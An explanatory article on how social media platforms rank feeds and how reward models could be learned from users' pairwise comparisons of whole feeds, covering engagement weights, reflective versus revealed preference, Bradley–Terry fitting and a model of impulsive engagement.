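# Learning what social media users want from pairwise comparisons of feeds: reflective and revealed preferences

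## Feeds and the kinds of preference they can be built on

A feed is the ordered list of posts or videos that a social media platform selects for a user. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) rank their feeds largely by predicted engagement, placing a post near the top if a statistical model predicts that the user will click on it, reply to it or keep watching. This treats what people do as a guide to what they want. A platform could instead show people two feeds, ask which they prefer, fit a function to many such answers and use it to rank posts. The hope is that people who stop to think will endorse a different feed from the one they scroll through, and that the platform can then give them the one they endorse. However, people may not know what is good for them, and those who answer may not resemble those whose feeds the answers will shape.

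### How a platform makes a feed

In 2023 Twitter said that its software had to narrow roughly 500 million tweets a day to the handful that any one person would see. No platform can study every post for every user, so platforms select posts in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual stages, drawing partly on the experience of co-authors at Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderation removes posts that break the rules. A fast, rough search then finds a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. A slower model scores each candidate, the system sorts them by score, and a last pass adjusts the order so that the top of the list is not all on one topic or from one source. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced these stages through the code that X released in 2025. In that code, the search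 gathered about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the user followed and some from accounts the user did not follow, and a filter dropped any post more than 48 hours old.

Most of what a user sees depends on the score each post gets. Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviours that occur in ordinary use of a platform and seem to correlate with value to the user, the company or somebody else. For each kind of behaviour, a model trained on past records estimates how likely the user is to do it with a given post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

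Twitter published its weights in spring 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called this a first for a major platform. The formula is history now, since X has replaced both the model and the weights, but it is still an easy example to follow. It covered ten kinds of engagement, which Landian News, in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, listed in full:

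| Predicted behaviour (Twitter, April 2023) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |
| "Good click" on a profile | 12 |
| "Good click" on the tweet | 11 |
| "Good click" on the tweet, second version | 10 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet" | −74 |
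| Report | −369 |

Narayanan was glad that the list had no prediction of whether a user would merely pause over a tweet while scrolling, because people pause over a lot of trash. But Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, count a similar signal among the ten on the list, lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

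A reply weighed 27 times as much as a like, but replies had less than 27 times the influence on the ranking, because each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action and people reply to far fewer posts than they like. Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a news report, a 3% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The report scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.0675, or about 0.15. A quarrel between two strangers, which she has a 2% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to, scores 0.01 + 0.54, or 0.55. A 0.1% chance that she reports the quarrel subtracts 0.369, which leaves it at about 0.18, still above the news report.

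Employees usually choose these weights, because the data don't determine them. They rely on live experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, as *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) explains, and they can choose badly. For example, when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each five times the weight of an ordinary thumbs-up. Internal evidence tied the high weight on the angry face to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

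X has replaced the 2023 formula but kept its general design. X's 2025 code predicted fifteen kinds of engagement, by Bekavac and Mayer's count. The model X described in 2026, in xAI's *X algorithm*, derives from the Grok language model but still outputs probabilities that the system weights and combines. X published the weights it uses on 13 August 2026, and copying a link to a post now counts forty times as much as liking it, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Facebook's predictions, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, include whether a user will take a screenshot of a post or click the RSVP button on an event. Platforms predict engagement partly for commercial reasons. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that session length and return visits measure the attention that companies sell to advertisers.

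### One user, four answers

Suppose a user named Nora spends an hour one evening reading political arguments between strangers. Her revealed preference, which is what an observer infers she wants from what she did, is for these arguments. Milli and colleagues say that engagement ranking relies on revealed preference. It treats Nora's attention to a post as a sign that she wanted to see it, so it will probably show her more arguments the next day.

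When asked, Nora says she wants news. This is a stated preference, which is what a person says she wants, with or without much thought. Stated preferences can differ from behaviour. For example, the Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked for them. But Nora answered in two seconds, and people also say "news" when they want to seem serious, so her answer may not reflect what she wants.

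Suppose instead that she sees a summary of her last month, which shows that she spent forty hours in the app, nine of them on quarrels. She thinks about it for fifteen minutes and decides she wants to spend fewer hours there. This is a reflective preference, one that a person endorses after time, information and deliberation. Her clicks suggested the opposite, and a survey about which posts she likes would not have included "fewer hours" as an answer.

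Even then Nora may be wrong. Suppose she would benefit most from a group of birdwatchers in her town who post where they will meet on Sunday. She has never tried birdwatching and would not pick it from a list. Her reflection can miss her welfare, meaning what is in fact good for her, because she can only reflect on what she knows or can imagine. Some philosophers define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. That definition removes the gap between informed preference and welfare, but it helps little in practice because nobody who answers a survey is fully informed.

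Researchers do not always keep these notions separate. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli and colleagues define the true value of a post as how the user would value it on reflection, which is close to welfare but not the same. The study of Twitter describes survey answers as preferences that people give "in a more reflective way" than clicks. That comparison is reasonable, but an answer people give to a pop-up question while they are scrolling is a stated preference, and whether it is also reflective depends on how the researchers asked.

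### Behaviour, surveys and paid ratings

Stray and colleagues compare three sources of evidence for a platform that wants to go beyond revealed preference. Behaviour is the most plentiful by many orders of magnitude, and it includes some deliberate signals, such as a thumbs-down, as well as passive ones. But it is hard to interpret. The time a person spends on an article can depend on whether it was the first one she opened from a list. And if older people read more slowly, a system that uses reading time to measure satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

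Platforms can use surveys to ask users about their preferences directly. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. But only a very small fraction of users see such questions. The wording also affects the answers, people skew their answers towards what others would approve of, and some do not take the survey seriously.

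Paid raters can apply a set definition, such as one for clickbait, to large numbers of posts. But they cost money, their labels are noisy and inconsistent, and the results depend on whom the company recruited.

Companies often combine the first two sources. They train a model to predict from behaviour how a given user would answer a survey question, then rank by the prediction, so that a small number of answers can inform everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues approve of this but warn that a predicted answer is only a proxy, which the company has to keep checking against real answers. Meta (2026) similarly argues that recommenders usually rely on activity such as watch time and likes, and that adding users' reports of, say, how well a video matched their interests can improve the recommendations. Learning from comparisons is a similar approach, except that users answer a different kind of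 question.

### Asking which of two is better

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two options is better without scoring either. When the options are whole feeds, a user sees two lists of perhaps twenty posts each and says which she would rather have. Comparing whole feeds is worth the effort because some faults appear only in the list as a whole. A user may enjoy one quarrel but not twenty in a row, and asking her to judge each quarrel separately would not show this.

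People often find it easier to compare two feeds than to score each one. To give a feed seven out of ten, Nora needs some idea of what a seven means and has to apply it consistently across feeds. Even then, her seven may not mean the same as her neighbour's. If one of them scores more strictly, they can prefer the same feed in every pair but never give a feed the same score. To compare two feeds, Nora only has to decide which one she prefers.

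But an answer of "the second one" doesn't show whether the second feed was good or merely less bad, or how much the user preferred it, so a platform needs many answers to learn what it could have learned from a few trustworthy scores. Comparing can also be difficult. Stray and colleagues list repeated choices between two options among the formal methods that are "quite demanding" of participants, and forty posts are a lot to read for one answer.

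People's answers cover only the feeds they compared, and a reward model extends them to the rest. The model is a function that scores a post or feed from its description, and a computer adjusts it until the feeds people preferred mostly score higher. In machine learning, "reward" means the quantity a system is built to maximize, which here is the score. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard formula for turning a difference in score into a probability of being preferred. If Nora and people with similar habits keep choosing the feed with fewer quarrels, quarrels will come to score lower, including ones that nobody has yet compared.

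### Where the proposal came from

Vendrov and Nixon (2019) wrote *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* for effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort will do the most good. They argued that the big platforms optimise what is easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, and that these measures correlate only weakly with what users care about. A better recommender would aim at what users would want to do "if they had more information and more time to deliberate". For example, it might show a user each month how her time had divided between politics, sport, entertainment and education, and let her set the division she would like. They also hoped that work on recommenders would help with the larger problem of aligning advanced AI with human values. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was weak and speculative, though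 they did not think their main argument depended much on it.

Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *What are you optimizing for?*, started from what companies were already doing. When a company noticed a problem such as clickbait, it had people label examples, trained a classifier on the labels and ranked the offending posts lower. This worked, but it dealt with one problem at a time, often after the problem had spread. Fixing one problem could also cause another, since a feed optimized for time in the app instead of clicks may have less clickbait but be more addictive. The problems that got attention were also the ones that designers and their friends could see.

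Among other remedies, the three proposed building recommenders around judgements that are informed, deliberative and perhaps retrospective. Arguments in AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics favour such judgements over immediate ones, and many people say they watch more television than they endorse afterwards. In the paper's example, a user sees a summary of the past month's recommendations and of her usage, reflects on it for some time, and then rates how happy she is with it or how well it fits her goals.

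Vendrov and Nixon's user sets a target, and the user in the 2020 paper gives a rating, so neither user compares two feeds. Both examples contributed the standard, which is the user's own considered judgement. Pairwise comparison is one way to collect that judgement.

### From a question to a ranked feed

A platform that wanted to rank by considered comparisons would have to do roughly the following.

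1. Decide what to ask. "Which feed do you prefer?" and "Which feed would you rather have had for the past month?" may get different answers from the same person, and a summary of her usage may change both.
2. Find raters, the people who will make the comparisons, and keep track of who declined. The user base is everyone whose feed the model will rank, and people with a quarter of an hour to spare for a survey may not be typical of it.
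3. Build the pairs out of posts that each rater might really have seen. Two nearly identical feeds teach very little, and two that differ in every respect leave it unclear what she was choosing between.
4. Collect the answers, with as much time and information as the question calls for.
5. Fit the reward model, giving extra weight to groups that make up a larger share of the user base than of the raters.
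6. Test it on comparisons that played no part in the fitting, and see whether it also works for people unlike those who answered.
7. Connect it to the live system. Raters judged whole feeds, but the ranking stage usually scores posts one at a time, because scoring entire lists is slower and more expensive, so engineers have to get from one to the other. They also have to decide how much predicted engagement to leave in the formula.
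8. Sort the candidates, show the feed and go on asking, since tastes change and the people who write posts soon learn what ranks well.

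## From comparisons of feeds to a reward function

Engineers turn people's choices between feeds into a reward model by assuming a formula that links scores to choices, then searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Write r(A) for the reward, or score, of feed A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers feed A to feed B is

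P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, each feed has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring feed a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The probability never reaches 100%, which allows for a person who misreads a post or clicks the wrong button. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins. Zermelo described the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that almost everyone who trains language models on human judgements reduces them to a chosen and a rejected answer and fits this formula.

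The score has to depend on something about the feed. Suppose it depends on two features:

r = 2 × (share of friends' posts) − 3 × (share of hostile posts)

In feed A, 60% of the posts come from friends and 10% are hostile, so it scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. In feed B the shares are 40% and 30%, so it scores 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a probability of 0.73 that a person will prefer A.

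### Fitting the weights

In practice nobody knows the 2 and the −3 in advance. For any candidate weights, the model gives each recorded answer a probability, and the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(chosen feed preferred to rejected feed)

Under the weights above, a choice of A adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the total, and a choice of B adds log 0.27, or −1.31. The best weights bring the total closest to zero. A computer can find them as follows.

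1. For each comparison, subtract the features of the rejected feed from those of the chosen one. If Nora, the user from the earlier examples, chooses A over B, the differences are 0.2 for friends' posts and −0.2 for hostile posts.
2. Start with any weights, such as zero for both.
3. Calculate p, the probability that the current weights give to the choice she made.
4. Add to each weight a small step size times (1 − p) times the difference in that feature.
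5. Go through the answers again and again, and stop when predictions on a separate set of comparisons no longer improve.

Suppose the weights are already 2 and −3, the step size is 1, and Nora chooses A. Then 1 − p is 0.27, and each weight moves by 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.05. The new weights are 2.05 and −3.05, and the predicted chance of A rises from 73.1% to 73.5%. If she had chosen B, to which the model gave a lower probability, the weights would have moved almost three times as far in the opposite direction, to 1.85 and −2.85, and the chance of A would have fallen to 71.9%. Real systems take much smaller steps and average over many answers.

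Both weights moved by the same amount because this answer does not show whether Nora chose A for its friends' posts or for its lack of hostile ones. Weights of 5 and 0, or of 0 and −5, would also have given A a 73% chance. To distinguish between these possibilities, the platform needs other pairs, such as two feeds with equal shares of friends' posts and different shares of hostile ones.

In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler treats the model as a special case of logistic regression and points out that the estimated probabilities can go to 0 or 1. If the less hostile feed wins every comparison, a weight of −30 on hostility fits better than −3, and −300 better still. When each feed has its own score and no features, a finite estimate exists only if, for every way of dividing the feeds into two groups, some feed in each group has beaten a feed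 in the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives this condition, and under it Zermelo's original fitting procedure converges to the estimate from any positive starting point. The procedure keeps a strength for each feed, equal to exp(r), and repeatedly replaces it with the feed's number of wins divided by the sum, over its comparisons, of 1 / (own strength + opponent's strength).

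*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, which learns its own features instead of relying on a person's list. Most later work on learning rewards from comparisons builds on this paper. People watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and chose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, a robot learned to do backflips, for which there was no ready-made reward. An answer of "equally good" counted as half a vote for each clip. To keep the fit from becoming too extreme, the researchers penalised large weights in the network and assumed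 that people answer at random 10% of the time.

### What the answers cannot settle

The fitted scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. So a score of 0.9 does not mean that feed A is good, or that Nora is better off with it than with no feed. To find that out, the platform would have to include closing the app as an option in the comparisons.

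The scale depends on an assumption about noise. A gap of 1 means that people choose the better feed 73% of the time, which could mean that they hardly care about the difference or that they care a lot but answer carelessly. If the same people slow down and choose it 88% of the time, the fitted gap doubles, though they may like the two feeds as much as before. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that the scale comes from the assumed form of the noise, since comparisons made without mistakes would fit equally well with all the rewards doubled.

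Some models also try to estimate the noise, but then the scale of the rewards again can't be determined from the comparisons, because doubling both the rewards and the noise predicts the same choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) recovers the scale with extra judgements about whether a single answer meets each of two fixed standards. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison-based Conversational Recommender System with Relative Bandit Feedback*, ask users which of two categories they prefer, such as the films of two directors, and learn the scale from clicks on recommended items.

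Careless answers can also hide the direction of a preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of a choice as attention times the difference in reward, plus a default, which is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to its reward. A 73% chance of choosing A corresponds to log-odds of 1. This could come from a reward difference of 1 with full attention and no default, or equally from a reward difference of −1 with attention of 0.5 and a default of 1.5 towards A. In the second case, Nora would have chosen B if she had read both feeds properly. The paper proves that any rewards can fit the data given some set of defaults, so a larger model or more answers of the same kind cannot solve the problem. A platform can cancel the habit of picking the feed on the left by swapping sides at random, but this does not cancel the pull of a familiar face at the top of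 a feed.

### Comparing posts and comparing feeds

A platform could ask people to compare posts instead of feeds. Posts are quicker to read, and the ranking stage scores posts anyway. If people judged a feed by adding up their opinions of its posts, the platform would lose nothing by asking about posts.

Summing post scores gives each post the same credit regardless of what else is in the feed. If a joke scores 1 and a news report scores 0.8, the highest-scoring feed of twenty posts is twenty jokes, even if they are all versions of the same joke. Reordering the posts doesn't change the sum either. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) notes that in recommenders generally, showing one of two nearly interchangeable items makes the other less attractive, and a lower-scoring item may complement the first one better.

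A less obvious problem arises if people only compare feeds of the same length, say twenty posts. Adding 0.1 to every post's score adds 2 to each feed's total, so it doesn't change which feed people are predicted to prefer. But it can change whether a twenty-first post is worth showing, since a post that scored −0.05 now scores 0.05. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves more generally that when length can vary, two reward functions can predict the same preferences but recommend different behaviour. Nora's wish to spend fewer hours in the app is a wish about length, so no number of comparisons between feeds of equal length would reveal it.

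A person who compares whole feeds can take variety, repetition and order into account. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of both whole feeds and individual posts. Participants described a feed they wanted. Some then refined the description in an interview with a language model, and a model picked posts from the social network Bluesky to match each version. Participants rated the top twenty posts in each of two feeds and then said which feed they preferred. In a first study, with 102 people, they approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds and 60% of those in the feeds built from the original descriptions. When they compared individual posts from the two feeds, their choices agreed with the interview feed's ranking 61% of the time and with the original feed's ranking 48% of the time. Yet only 40% preferred the interview feed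 as a whole, and 38% preferred the original.

That near-tie may be partly chance, because only about half of the 102 participants had an interview. In the main study, which had 400 people and a better interview, the two measures agreed. Participants approved of 56% of posts in the interview feed and 50% in the original, and 48% preferred the interview feed while 29% preferred the original. But many of those who preferred the original complained about lack of variety, and one called the interview feed "extremely repetitive". The system scored one post at a time, and Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that it could not handle goals such as balance across a feed.

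Participants also differed in how strictly they rated posts, a problem that comparisons avoid. Those who had been interviewed rated the posts in their original feeds lower than other participants did, perhaps because the interview had made them stricter.

### Which post earned the answer

Comparing feeds takes more participants than rating posts. To have a 90% chance of detecting the effects they expected, Popowski and colleagues needed about 200 participants per condition for the feed comparison and 120 for the post ratings. Each participant rated forty posts but compared the feeds only once.

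A plain choice between two feeds of twenty posts gives at most one bit of information about all forty posts. Nora may have chosen feed A for three posts from her sister, or to avoid a single quarrel in feed B. Working out which posts determined her choice is called credit assignment. Researchers in other fields call the same problem multiple instance learning, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes as predicting labels for single items when only bags of items have labels.

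The usual solution is to collect many answers about overlapping feeds. Her sister's posts appear alongside different posts in different feeds, and if she keeps choosing those feeds, the fit raises the score of her sister's posts. This fails if two kinds of post always appear together. If every feed with posts from her sister also contains local news, no number of answers will show how much each contributes to her choices.

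When the lists being compared are shorter, it is easier to work out which posts led someone to prefer one over the other. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips taught their model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length. A platform could similarly have people compare stretches of five posts, but it would not learn about effects that build up over a longer feed, such as people having had enough of quarrels by the tenth one.

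There is also evidence that people do not judge simply by adding up rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which differences in regret predicted people's choices between clips better than differences in summed reward. Regret means how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Users might judge feeds this way too, and forgive a dull feed on a day when their friends posted nothing.

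### What the reward model looks at

Engineers can use feed-level answers to fit several kinds of reward model. The simplest, used in the worked example, scores a feed from a few measured features. It has few weights, so it needs relatively few answers, and anyone can read the weights and dispute them. However, when the features are shares of posts, the feed's score is just the average of its posts' scores. A feed of twenty posts with twelve from friends and two hostile ones scores (12 × 2 − 2 × 3) / 20 = 0.9, regardless of the posts' order or how similar they are. To make the score reflect repetition, someone has to think of a feature that measures it, such as the share of posts on the most common topic.

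An additive model gives every post a score, usually with a neural network, and adds up the scores. Christiano and colleagues scored clips this way, by summing scores for their individual moments. An additive model can pick up qualities of posts that nobody thought to list, and it produces the post scores that a ranking stage needs, but it cannot account for the order of the posts or for how one post changes the value of another.

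A whole-list model gives a single score to all the posts in order. It can represent a third quarrel being worse than the first, but it has far more to learn from each one-bit answer, and its score does not show what any one post contributed. Recommender companies already use models that look at whole lists. *Slate-Aware Ranking for Recommendation* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the common practice of adding a re-ranking stage that takes account of how items affect one another. *HiGR* (2025), a system from the Chinese company Tencent, generates entire lists. When its developers removed a term that rewards variety, the diversity score fell from 0.62 to 0.59, but the measures of accuracy hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the loss of variety on their own.

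A compromise is to add up the post scores and subtract a penalty for each pair of posts on the same topic. A feed of twenty jokes contains 190 such pairs, while a feed with two posts on each of ten topics contains 10. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per pair. If each joke scores 1, the feed of jokes scores 20 − 9.5 = 10.5. If the posts in the varied feed average 0.8, that feed scores 16 − 0.5 = 15.5. The fitting procedure can estimate the penalty from the same feed comparisons as the post scores.

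### Choosing the pairs

A thousand feeds make 499,500 pairs, so the platform has to decide which ones to show. When two feeds differ in only one feature, the information a comparison gives about that feature's weight is proportional to p(1 − p)d², where d is the difference in the feature and p is the probability that the person picks the first feed. If the feeds are nearly identical, d is close to zero. If they are very different, almost everyone makes the same choice and p(1 − p) is close to zero. If the true weight on the share of hostile posts is −3, pairs whose shares differ by 0.8 are about five times as informative as pairs that differ by 0.2, and slightly more informative than pairs that differ by 1. At a difference of 0.8, about 92% of people would choose the milder feed, so pairs that divide people evenly are not the best for learning the size of this weight.

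The calculation requires the weight that the platform is trying to find, so the platform must start with a guess and update it. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Xie and colleagues chose the two categories whose comparison should most reduce the error in their recommendations. Checking every pair is slow, so they also had a faster version that picks one category and then looks for the best category to compare it with. This version performs almost as well.

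The comparisons also have to connect different kinds of feeds. If people compare knitting feeds only with knitting feeds and football feeds only with football feeds, and the two kinds have no features in common, the platform can add any constant to all the football scores without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons, so it has no basis for ranking a football post against a knitting post. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that learned scores are comparable only between items or features that similar comparisons connect.

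Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turned this idea into a measure of how well a set of comparisons covers the differences a model must later judge. They trained reward models for language-model answers on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on general instructions. Two datasets that concentrated on safety had fairly large gaps between the scores of the compared answers but poor coverage, and models trained on them ordered 74% and 75% of the test pairs correctly. The third had smaller gaps and the best coverage, and reached 78%. The fourth, which came from the same source as the test data, had large gaps and good coverage, and reached 82%. Similarly, a platform that collects most of its comparisons on political feeds should expect its reward model to be less accurate on feeds about football.

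### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The formula assumes that the people comparing feeds have a fixed score for every feed and that their choices contain one particular kind of noise. Lambert doubts that real preferences fit these assumptions, since they change while people are labelling, depend on how the question is framed and are sometimes circular (a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A). The formula can also fail when comparisons from people who disagree are pooled.

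Pukdee and colleagues proved that when the model is wrong, the fitting procedure finds the version of it whose predicted probabilities are closest to people's true ones, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log-likelihood from using the wrong probability. Because of this weighting, the result depends on which pairs the platform happened to show.

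Suppose Nora enjoys a few quarrels but not many, and a feed with q quarrels is worth q − q²/10 to her, which peaks at five quarrels. The platform fits a model that gives every quarrel the same score. If she only compares feeds with two quarrels and feeds with four, which are worth 1.6 and 2.4 to her, the fitted score is +0.4 per quarrel, and the model ranks a feed made up entirely of quarrels highest. If she only compares feeds with ten and feeds with twelve, worth 0 and −2.4, the score is −1.2 per quarrel, and the model ranks a feed with no quarrels highest. Her tastes are the same in both cases, and more comparisons of either kind would make the platform more confident in the wrong score without correcting it.

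Scores cannot reproduce circular preferences. Suppose people prefer news to friends' posts 70% of the time, friends' posts to jokes 70% of the time, and jokes to news 70% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the fitted scores are all equal. If people compare news with friends' posts ten times as often as they make either of the other comparisons, the fitted scores rank news first, jokes second and friends' posts last, which contradicts the majority preference in two of the three pairs.

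Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which they knew the true probabilities. When the choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When the choices did not follow the formula, the same increase cut the error only from 10.2 points to 6.6, even though the scores kept approaching the best available approximation.

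This makes the choice of pairs matter more. A clever choice gets the platform to the same answer faster if the model is right, but can lead to a different answer if the model is wrong. The safest course is to take a good share of the pairs from feeds that the live system might have to choose between, and to test the fitted model on those pairs.

### Comparisons that no person made

The Bradley–Terry formula can be fitted to any set of choices, whoever made them and for whatever reason, so a reward model learned from pairwise comparisons can be a model of engagement. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a recommender that learns from "human preferences", which it fits as Christiano and colleagues did, with the Bradley–Terry formula and a sum of rewards. Xue, Sun and colleagues recorded the histories of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform over several months. They then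 drew 20,000 pairs of users and took a stretch of 100 recommendation requests from each user's history. The label for each pair marks which of the two stretches is better.

The paper describes a human teacher who supplies the labels, and it suggests crowdsourcing as a cheap way to get them. But for the experiments, the researchers wrote a short program they call a "scripted teacher". It compared each session's length and the time until the next visit with that user's averages, and turned each ratio into a level from 0 to 5. It then labeled the stretch with the higher total level as the preferred one. The researchers ran separate tests for session length, visit frequency and a mixture of the two, and no person chose between two histories in any of them.

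The recommender beat the best of seven alternatives by 21% on session length and 55% on visit frequency, in an offline test that used the same levels as the labels. The paper's stated aim was longer sessions and more frequent visits, so the recommender succeeded on those terms, but these gains are not evidence that people preferred the resulting feed.

Human labellers would probably not have changed this. According to the paper, a user who visits more often and watches more is satisfied, and a teacher will obviously prefer her history to that of a user who is drifting away. A crowd worker who followed that reasoning would judge a stranger's history by how active the stranger had become. If Nora's use of the app rose to forty hours one month, and she then thought about it and decided to cut down to ten the next, the worker would mark the first month as better.

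## Why choices made inside a feed can mislead

A crowd worker who marks Nora's forty-hour month as the better one assumes that people spend more time in an app when it serves them better. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a platform makes this assumption about users with conflicting preferences. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit. It can still make them worse off because it observes what they do but not how much they benefit.

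### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user reads posts one at a time, and two selves share control of her decisions. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and it benefits from each post until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. If that post appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. In their analogy, the platform is a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

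Three numbers describe the posts in a feed. Their value is what an average post is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested. Their span, q, is the probability after each post that the reflective self wants to continue. Their moreishness, p, is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Reading also takes time that the user could spend on something else. One unit of utility is what she would get elsewhere in the time it takes to read one post.

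A session then has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to stay, and it makes no difference whether the impulsive self does too. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user stays only as long as each post happens to appeal to her impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. She gets nothing out of these extra posts and loses one unit on each. So

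average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (value − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the utility comes out negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose the posts have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, and the platform gradually makes them more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness p | Average session (posts) | Average utility |
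|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Each post the platform adds to the average session lowers the user's utility by one unit. An engineer who tracks session length sees steady improvement until sessions are three times as long, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

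### Two feeds with the same sessions

Longer sessions can also be a sign that users are getting more out of a feed. Suppose one feed has a span of 0.75 and a moreishness of 0.5, another has these numbers swapped, and the posts in both have a value of 3. Sessions average five posts in both feeds, but the average utility is 7 in the feed with the longer span and 1 in the more moreish one. The full distribution of session lengths doesn't distinguish the feeds either. A session consists of one post, plus any more the reflective self wants, plus any the impulsive self adds. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these two additions without changing their sum, so sessions of any given length are equally common in both feeds.

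Asking users how satisfied they were at the end of a session would distinguish the two feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the average utility of a session of a given length, which a platform could compare with users' answers. By their formula, a session of ten posts has an average utility of about 14.5 in the feed with the longer span and about −1.5 in the more moreish one. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but also very moreish.

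Engagement and utility can diverge even in people with no impulsive self. Suppose a platform replaces one short tutorial with a long series that teaches the same thing, so that the value of a video falls from 3 to 1.5 and the span rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Sessions then grow from two videos to five, but utility falls from 4 to 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. If no posts are very moreish and all have about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

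People may also enjoy moreish posts on reflection, so a platform can't solve the problem by removing them all. Suppose value starts at 3 and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 of moreishness, and the span is still 0.5. Utility rises from 4 to 5 as moreishness goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at about 0.88.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that posts do not change over time, that users correctly estimate the value of an average visit, and that reading quarrels today does not make anyone want more of them tomorrow, as it might in a real addiction. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. The model shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but not how often it does. That depends on how moreish real posts are, and finding out takes evidence such as the Twitter survey.

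### A feed as a menu

In an extension of the model, the user chooses from several previews instead of taking whatever comes next. If each preview has a 10% chance of tempting her impulsive self, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty will. A longer list gives her reflective self better options, but that self makes the choice less often.

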